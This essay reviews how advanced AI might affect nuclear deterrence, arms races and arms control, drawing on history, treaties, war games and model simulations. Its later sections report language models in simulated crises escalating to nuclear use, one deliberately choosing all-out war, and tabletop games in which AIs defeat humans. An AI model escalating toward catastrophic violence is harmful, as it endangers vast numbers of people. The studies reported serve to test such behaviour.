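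But a navy can protect the submarines it already has. It can jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where other ships protect them. Fearon relays a more unusual suggestion that countries worried about submarines becoming easy to find at sea could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

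Both sides of the debate cite the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right about technology that both rivals have, but thinks AI could put one country many years ahead. The Cold War gives some support to each view. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for long periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But Winter-Levy judges that it could never have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces in one strike.

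### Finding mobile launchers

Trucks that carry missiles are easier to see than submarines, but they operate deep inside their own country and can move at night or under cloud, stopping in tunnels and beneath bridges. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search this material much faster. Even if it could not find a truck's exact position, it could shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard.

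Satellite radar works in darkness and through clouds, and a large enough network could watch the roads continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a network in 2028. Pimpale considers mobile launchers the easiest part of the problem and thinks a country could build a suitable network today without any lead in AI.

The countermeasures are also cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, cloth on top of the mesh blocks cameras, and dummy trucks create extra targets. Pimpale thinks a government could put these in place within months. An attacker might respond with lasers that detect exhaust fumes escaping from the covered roads, and the defender could then seal those roads or run the trucks on electricity. The launchers might survive at that stage, but they would no longer be cheap or able to use any ordinary road.

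Hiding protects mobile missiles and submarines only when they are away from their bases. Russia and China normally keep their mobile missiles in garrisons at known locations, and most countries have only some of their submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would have the best chance of success. A government that expected an attack could disperse its forces, though its rival might mistake this for preparation to strike first.

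### Disabling command and control

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI can't make these bunkers easier to destroy, but it could find flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken this part of a deterrent, and the hardest to assess.

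Governments can reduce the danger by keeping nuclear networks off the internet and running several systems on different software. Fearon also suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes, which a hacker cannot read remotely. Staying off the internet does not protect a network completely, since the Stuxnet worm reached offline Iranian computers. But an attacker would have trouble testing its malware. If it tried the malware on the real network, the defender might discover it and repair the flaw, or conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker could practice on a copy of the network, but the copy would be only as accurate as the information its spies had gathered.

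A successful cyberattack on nuclear command and control would probably only delay retaliation. Pimpale estimates very roughly that killing a country's leaders would delay it by ten minutes. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Fearon points out that an attacker who cut communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Disabling command and control is therefore mainly useful for supporting an attack on the weapons themselves.

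### Stopping the missiles that survive

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and travels through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. It can release several warheads among decoys that look the same to radar. Pimpale calls the present American defence grossly inadequate. It has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of destroying its target. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 percent chance of stopping it if the shots were independent, but the stock would then cover only 11 warheads, far fewer than a single surviving submarine could launch.

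AI might make interceptors cheaper and better at telling warheads from decoys. Pimpale thinks the price of one ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, so the combined price would fall only from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests putting several interceptors in one battery to share the cost.

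He also considers putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch, before the decoys separate. His estimate of $20 billion assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,600 today, and interceptors at $100,000 each. A 1988 American estimate for a similar project is equivalent to $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At today's launch price and the production cost estimated in 1988, the system would cost between $250 billion and $310 billion.

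Even 100,000 interceptors in orbit might not stop every missile from a single submarine. Only those passing near the launch site can reach a missile in time, and each works once, so Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit. The full system could stop ten missiles fired in quick succession from the same place, but some submarines carry 20. Winter-Levy mentions discussions in Washington of a different system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

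A rival can respond to missile defences by building more warheads and decoys, or missiles that change course in flight. It can also attack the defences directly, or falsify its own missile tests so that the defender's AI learns from misleading data. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon is a serious threat, because sonar and ordinary torpedoes could protect the coastal cities it might attack. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's country.

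After a successful first strike, however, missile defence would have to stop only the remaining missiles. Pimpale's case depends on combining a first strike with missile defence.

### How many warheads would arrive

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the combination is. Suppose a country has 200 warheads. Each has a 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, and each survivor has a 20 percent chance of getting past the defence. A given warhead therefore has a 1 percent chance of arriving (0.05 × 0.2), and two arrive on average. If the fate of each warhead is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is

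0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent. An attacker could destroy 95 percent of the arsenal, stop 80 percent of the rest, and still be very likely to lose at least one city.

For 90 percent confidence that no warhead arrives, each warhead's chance of arriving, *q*, must satisfy (1 − *q*)<sup>200</sup> = 0.9. This makes *q* about 0.05 percent, roughly a nineteenth of its original value. The attacker can reduce *q* this far by improving the strike, the defence or both.

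| Chance of surviving the strike | Chance of passing the defence | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2 | 13% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1 | 90% |

Pimpale is right that neither the attacker's strike nor its defence has to be perfect, because a warhead's chance of surviving the strike is multiplied by its chance of getting through the defence. But if the defender doubles its arsenal to 400 warheads, the attacker's confidence falls from 90 percent to 82 percent unless its strike or defence improves again.

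Treating the warheads as independent can mislead because many share the same submarine. If all 200 were on one submarine with a 5 percent chance of surviving, two would still arrive on average. The chance that none arrived would rise from 13 percent to 95 percent, but in the remaining 5 percent of cases about 40 would arrive. Neither the average nor the chance that none arrive shows how many would arrive if the submarine survived.

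Shared faults in the attacker's own systems are more worrying for the attacker. Suppose it is 90 percent confident of complete success with the third combination in the table, but there is a 20 percent chance that an unfamiliar decoy would fool every interceptor. Its real chance of complete success is then only about 72 percent, and if the decoy works, ten warheads arrive on average. The attacker could test its interceptors hundreds of times against the decoys it knows about and never discover the problem. This supports Fearon's objection that nobody can reliably estimate the odds for thousands of connected steps without a realistic test.

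Leaders would also have to decide how much damage they could accept. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics see little value in destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, since the other 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view would not need to destroy every weapon, so it might be tempted to attack sooner as AI improves.

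### Speed, secrecy and willingness to strike

The forecasts differ most over how quickly a rival could adapt. Pimpale assumes that a country with better AI would find new ways to locate and stop weapons faster than its rival could counter them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that many countermeasures are simple and do not need equally good AI. Covering roads takes months and building a satellite network takes years, so a defender who notices the network early has time to respond. AI could also help with deception. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making it harder for an attacker to know what is real.

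A state may struggle to notice that a rival is becoming able to defeat its deterrent, because nothing visible changes when an intelligence agency gets much better at analysing data it already collects. Winter-Levy therefore worries more about a sudden advance in analysis than about a huge construction project. Pimpale suggests that a country could secretly adapt communications satellites to look for submarines, but he accepts that it could not hide a large missile defence. His plan needs that defence to deal with the missiles that survive a surprise attack, so building it would warn the rival to disperse its forces and build more weapons, which seriously weakens the argument for such an attack.

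Pimpale and his critics also disagree about whether leaders would order an attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The United States did not launch a preventive nuclear attack when it alone had the bomb, partly because its leaders expected the public to oppose one. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint, because smaller warheads could then destroy silos and might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He adds that a country might not have to attack if its rival believed it could, since the threat alone would give it enormous leverage.

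Deterrence looks fairly secure for a large nuclear power with good AI of its own. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about China, which could use the time its weapons give it to develop better protection. The post's outlook for Russia is worse. Russia has a large arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and the post predicts that its economy and conventional forces will become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers are at greater risk because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. If each warhead has a 1 percent chance of getting through, there is a 61 percent chance that none arrives from an arsenal of 50, compared with 13 percent for an arsenal of 200.

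Economic decline alone might not make a nuclear state give in. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet still struggle to coerce it. But he and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could open a dangerous gap before other countries adapted, and they want governments to prepare for that even if it seems unlikely.

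### Fear of a strike that would fail

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were impossible. Fearon thinks a government is unlikely to plan one outside a crisis, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. For example, a leader who believes that waiting gives the enemy a 10 percent chance of destroying the country's missiles may put them on higher alert, which makes the enemy more afraid of attack and more inclined to act first.

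These reactions could begin long before anyone built the necessary satellites or interceptors. In his AI Frontiers article, Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals, rely more on launching on warning and threaten each other's satellites and chip factories. Many of the measures that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples include driving the trucks that carry nuclear missiles faster and giving junior commanders authority to launch in case their leaders are dead or out of contact.

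Lalwani therefore recommends steps that governments can take without knowing whether Pimpale is right. She advises them to be careful about describing AI as a race for a "wonder weapon", to search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, to include AI experts in nuclear policy and to keep crisis communication channels open.

### AI in nuclear decisions

Shorter warning times give governments a reason to use AI in their own nuclear systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI as increasingly integrated with nuclear command networks. An AI might sort radar and satellite data, estimate whether an attack is under way, or recommend a response. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the person making that decision can still depend entirely on AI for information about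 the attack.

An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that humans must keep control of early warning as well, at least until engineers can prevent problems such as hallucination, in which a model produces false information. An enemy could also feed false signals to an AI early-warning system. Developers have almost no examples of real nuclear attacks to train or test such a system on, so nobody could be sure how it would perform in one.

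Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 99 out of 100 alarms would then be false. Officers with half an hour could check an alarm against data from other sensors, and AI might help them do it faster, but a president with five minutes might have to trust the first warning.

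## What earlier arms races and treaties show

No country has yet had a decisive lead in military AI, but countries have held large leads in other weapons, faced nuclear-armed rivals and signed treaties with their enemies. Only a few such cases exist, and none involved a technology quite like AI.

### Four years with the only bomb

From 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Even so, the Soviet Union set up satellite governments in Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* links these events to President Truman's decision to emphasise atomic deterrence and to the founding of NATO. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret 1950 review of American strategy, credited atomic superiority with inhibiting Soviet aggression. But it also said that the bomb alone could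 not improve America's position in the Cold War, and that the country was not prepared to use atomic threats to force the Soviet Union into an agreement.

The bomb was also less decisive militarily than it sounds. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes war plans that treated it as a stronger version of the bombing of Germany and Japan. The Harmon Report of 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without much weakening the public's will to fight, and might even unite the country. Meanwhile, Soviet armies could have overrun much of Western Europe.

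Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. In 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked. Truman never made preventive war official policy, and in 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after he recommended such a war in an interview.

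*NSC 68* rejects such a war for several reasons. An atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, so a long war would follow in which Soviet forces might take most of Eurasia. Many Americans and even more of their allies would find a surprise attack repugnant, and it would be hard to build a stable international order afterwards. The National Security Council made an exception for an enemy attack that was under way or about to begin.

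The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than US intelligence expected, partly because Soviet spies had obtained details of the bomb's design. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, Truman responded by supporting work on a hydrogen bomb and ordering a strategic review. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within three years.

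People who favour racing to superintelligence can fairly reply that it might succeed where the bomb failed. An AI that could quietly disable an enemy's forces would avoid the long war and much of the moral objection. They can also argue that a stolen AI model is less useful than a stolen bomb design if the leader's AI keeps improving. But nuclear weapons also improved, and this gave neither side lasting dominance. Hydrogen bombs were hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, but a country whose cities could already be destroyed had little more to fear from a bigger bomb. The analogy therefore depends on whether additional AI capability also stops mattering at some point.

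### The longer lead in precision weapons

By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal and had more tanks in Europe. The Pentagon tried to offset those numbers with guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft. The results became clear in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States and its allies quickly defeated a large Iraqi army, although guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions they dropped. For roughly two decades afterwards, no rival could fight this way on a similar scale.

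This lead lasted longer than the nuclear monopoly largely because precision warfare depends on many things working together. An armed force needs advanced electronics, secure communications, satellites to find targets and guide weapons, and crews who have practised with all of it. Soviet officers understood the importance of these weapons early, but their country was weak in microelectronics. A stolen guided bomb would not have given them the rest of the system. The United States was also lucky that its main competitor collapsed in 1991.

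A trained AI model is more like the bomb design, because a thief who has the chips to run it gets most of its value as soon as he copies it. An armed force reorganised around AI is harder to copy. A country could therefore lose its lead in models while keeping its lead in using them. The lead in using them would be valuable in a conventional war, but even with precision weapons, the United States faced long insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan and could not disarm Russia.

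### Near-accidents under mutual deterrence

The first Soviet nuclear test did not immediately produce a stable balance. In the 1950s, both sides relied heavily on bombers at exposed airfields, which an enemy might destroy in a surprise attack. It took until the 1960s for both to have large numbers of missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Mutual deterrence can evidently coexist with an enormous arms race, since both sides then kept building and by the mid-1980s had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

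The balance also came close to failing by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, its captain considered firing it. In 1979, a training exercise loaded on American warning computers looked like a Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

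The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that deterrence is safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would still have been about 46 percent (0.99<sup>77</sup>). Cold War leaders at least knew from nuclear tests what the weapons could do, whereas rivals in AI may have to guess what AI weapons can do.

### Do arms races lead to war?

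Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that disputes between major powers almost always led to war if an arms race came first and almost never did otherwise. In *simple tests for arms races war*, Miller (2025) compares Wallace's figures with two later studies and adds a test on newer data.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
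| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result was far too strong. He never published his measure of arms races, and most of his evidence came from splitting the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of states. Paul Diehl corrected for such problems and found a difference small enough to be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried several measures and sets of disputes, and found that arms races were associated with escalation to war in all of them. The figures in the table come from one of her tests. Miller gets a similar result for confrontations between strategic rivals, counting those with at least 1,000 deaths as wars, but he describes his measure of military build-ups as unfinished.

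According to the later figures, disputes after an arms race led to war about two or three times as often as other disputes, but still only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't show that the arms races caused the wars, because states that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose 25 percent of disputes between bitter enemies and 5 percent of other disputes lead to war, whether or not there is an arms race. If 80 of 100 disputes after an arms race are between bitter enemies, 21 will lead to war. If 60 of 400 disputes without an arms race are between bitter enemies, 32 will lead to war. The resulting rates of 21 and 8 percent are almost exactly Miller's, even though arms races cause no wars in this example.

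Miller reduces the problem by comparing only rivals, but does not remove it, because some rivals are much more hostile than others. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Nioutsikos adds that rivalry between two states does not explain how their military build-ups turn into an arms race.

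The statistics also can't include disputes that never began because a build-up deterred someone. Still, none of the four studies finds fewer wars after arms races, so they don't support the old maxim that preparing for war brings peace. Their relevance to AI is limited, because military spending and troop numbers may reveal little about a contest in which private companies do much of the work.

### Treaties to preserve a balance

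In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for nuclear technology and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work by Boudreaux, who concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

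By 1950, American officials had little enthusiasm for nuclear control either. The National Security Council feared that such control would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had larger conventional forces, so the council wanted limits on those forces too. Even if the Soviet Union had unexpectedly accepted both, American officials would have had to think carefully about whether to agree. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China has a similar weakness to the Baruch Plan, because the country that is behind would again be expected to stop trying to catch up.

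The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided part of this problem by giving the second-rank powers a share they could accept, at least for a time. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France limited their large warships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 to avoid a ruinously expensive race. The treaty had no inspections, probably because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. It left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the same powers limited only in 1930. Japan grew unwilling to accept its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later.

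Large data centres are the closest thing in AI to battleships, because they are expensive, few and visible. But a battleship's tonnage remained a reasonable guide to its strength for years, while the same chips can produce better AI as methods improve. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year, after five years a country still within its limit could train a model that would originally have needed 32 times as many chips. A treaty on chips would therefore need regular revision, and every revision would give a dissatisfied country a chance to leave, as Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s.

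In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build missile defences at no more than two sites, later reduced to one. They remained vulnerable so that neither would have to keep adding missiles to be sure it could retaliate, and they checked on each other mainly by satellite. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also keep rivals vulnerable, but through threats rather than by agreement. Another difference is that the treaty covered large radars and launchers that satellites could see.

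### A ban that one side secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but includes no routine inspections. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme, partly hidden inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

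This precedent is worrying for AI because biological research, like AI, has mostly peaceful uses, and a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one. It supports the view of Dodge and Hochberg that an adversary may sign a treaty in order to cheat. But the convention was unusually easy to cheat on. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although weaker earlier ones had failed.

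Dodge and Hochberg's other main example is Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they write that the other powers knew about these violations and lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have stopped Germany, though they might have exposed the Soviet programme.

### Why some limits hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) survey attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They call an attempt successful if states actually held back, even if some cheated or the restraint eventually ended. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work.

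States want to limit a weapon when it seems more horrible than useful, and usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have found them far too valuable to give up. To make a limit work, states need a clear rule, the practical ability to obey it and a way to check whether others are obeying it. It also helps if few countries have to agree. Legal status seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements. They usually hold back because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

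The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently meets these conditions almost perfectly. It draws a clear line, and armies can still use "dazzlers" that blind the enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked remarkably well, but states lost very little by accepting it, so it is weak evidence that they would give up a powerful weapon.

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both feared attacks on their cities and at first avoided bombing them. That restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. Yet neither country used poison gas against the other. Scharre and Lamberth, following Thomas Schelling, attribute the difference to the simplicity of the rule "no gas". Governments could keep gas in storage under central control, and any use would have been unmistakable. A rule that allowed bombing near cities but not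 in them was harder to keep because pilots often missed their targets.

In the Second World War, states abandoned rules that made submarines nearly useless as weapons. Treaties in the 1930s required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them and to provide for their crews' safety. But a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for extra passengers. In 1939, Hitler ordered the German navy to follow the rules, but he relaxed them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

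These cases suggest which rules for military AI might survive a war. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is nearly as simple as "no gas", though it would be harder to check whether others obeyed it. Militaries may abandon a requirement that an officer carefully review every target, as they did the submarine rules, if the review takes so long that the enemy shoots first.

The conditions are useful for thinking about new proposals but are not a tested formula. Scharre and Lamberth derived them partly from the same cases the conditions are used to explain. They also allow exceptions, such as the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were complicated but succeeded, they argue, because they had only two parties and applied in peacetime. With so many factors and so few cases, it is easy to explain any outcome after the fact.

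### Limits of the nuclear analogy

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear technology is a well-defined set of techniques and needs materials found only in some places. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy in hours. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model could write a legal brief and, a few hours later, help with a cyberattack, without any change that an inspector could count. They conclude that limits on AI cannot work. But they also want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which assumes that governments can track at least some of this hardware. Nuclear arms control is therefore a much better analogy for controlling AI hardware than for controlling models.

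Governments controlled the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to make its own companies comply, perhaps at great cost to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and one defection encourages others. This is a serious problem for cheap military software, but the most advanced models still come from so few developers that a few governments could regulate most of them.

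Sharing the benefits of AI in return for restraint also has a nuclear precedent. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to make nuclear technology available for peaceful uses through an international agency. Some of the resulting technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes, as Dodge and Hochberg point out in a section that they say an AI model largely wrote. An AI-sharing agreement could fail in the same way, because a general model is useful to both hospitals and armies.

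Scharre and Lamberth prefer to compare AI with the industrial revolution. They argue that a pledge to use "no AI" in war would be as unrealistic as a pledge in the 1890s to use no industrial technology, but that states did ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. They recommend that early rules describe what a weapon is meant to do, because technical details change. For example, the ban agreed at The Hague in 1899 covered projectiles that spread poison gas, but not the canisters on the ground from which Germany released gas in 1915.

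## War games, simulated crises and opinion surveys

Few historical cases resemble a race for AI, so researchers have created artificial ones. In a war game, people play governments or companies in an invented crisis. Some researchers now have language models play the leaders instead. Others use surveys and interviews to ask people what they want their own country to do.

### Crises for one government

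RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Each exercise starts with an acute crisis for American security or the economy that is also a sign that transformative AI is on its way. The participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council. They work under a simulated National Security Advisor to decide what the crisis means and recommend a response.

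Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. That averages about 13 players per run and fewer than six runs per scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts had to deal with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

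The "Robot Insurgency" scenario deals more with rivals. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times and found that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for an attack. For example, a government that blames China may want to retaliate, but if the attacker is an AI that nobody controls, the government may need China's help to stop it.

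The designers steer these exercises in several ways. They choose the crisis, so the exercises cannot show whether real officials would have noticed it in time. Players also discuss a list of options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, as RAND describes, and may not think of a response missing from the list. All the players belong to one government, so nobody learns how Beijing would have reacted to their decision.

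### Games with rival teams

Other games put the rivals in the same room. In Intelligence Rising, teams represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. They spend resources on research, diplomacy or secret operations, and dice help decide what succeeds. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Teams repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and protecting AI projects from hackers often mattered a great deal.

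A published account of one five-player game describes both racing and negotiation. China's player, who had played before, put large resources into secret moves from the start and gained a powerful advantage in cyber operations. The American team led an effort to cooperate on safety research and stop the development of advanced AI through an international agreement. China's strategy may reflect an experienced player's knowledge of the rules more than fear of the United States.

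TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a similar exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The players chose the ban, but the moderator decided that it made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both teams also believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power, a belief that advocates of racing need to defend.

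Small changes to the roles can reverse a result. A player in two tabletop exercises from the AI Futures Project reported that in one, a competent American government that greatly feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and fearful government and also refused to accept American dominance, while the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to. The AIs won easily, which the player attributed to China having much less leverage than the United States. The person playing the AIs also drew their goals at random, so it is unclear from two games how much of the difference was luck.

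People in these games race, negotiate and, as MIRI noted of two other exercises, sabotage each other. The games are good for revealing moves that planners had overlooked, but much less useful for estimating how likely each move is, because the players know that nobody will die if they are wrong and often were already interested in AI risk.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

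In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Any action from nuclear signalling upwards carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

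In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike or went further. The table shows how often each model reached these levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
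| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action from limited nuclear use upwards as use, but two of the higher options only threaten an attack on cities. The 14 percent figure for GPT-5.2 represents two cases. According to the main text, the model chose a less extreme action both times and an accident escalated it to all-out war, but according to some footnotes, the model chose all-out war itself. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

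None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and usually stayed below tactical nuclear use. When games ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation, but the result is a good reason to test models under time pressure before trusting them to be cautious.

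### How the rules rewarded escalation

The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The number of survivors did not affect the result. A model that made concessions while its opponent escalated would lose territory, which makes the lack of concessions less surprising. The rules also gave a threat against cities its full effect only after one side had used tactical nuclear weapons. A player that worked this out had a reason to use a nuclear weapon simply to make its later threats fully effective.

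Some of the instructions also pushed the models toward escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, they told each side that its enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In other games, one country was rising and the other declining. Payne treats the models' talk of closing windows of opportunity as support for the theory that shifts in power lead to war. But in one of these games, Claude wrote that, according to the scenario itself, the opportunity might not come again.

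The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the rules do not fully explain how far the models escalated. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

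When language models reason in the way a theory of deterrence predicts, that is not strong evidence for the theory. The models learned from human writing, including decades of Cold War strategy, so they may be repeating the theory.

### Single questions instead of whole games

Models' nuclear advice looks less escalatory when they answer separate questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country being advised and some of the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear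 threats in 8 to 22 percent.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because longer games give the models more chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. But for 95 percent of games to include it, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per decision, so the rules, the instructions and the opponent's earlier moves probably also contributed by making the models more aggressive.

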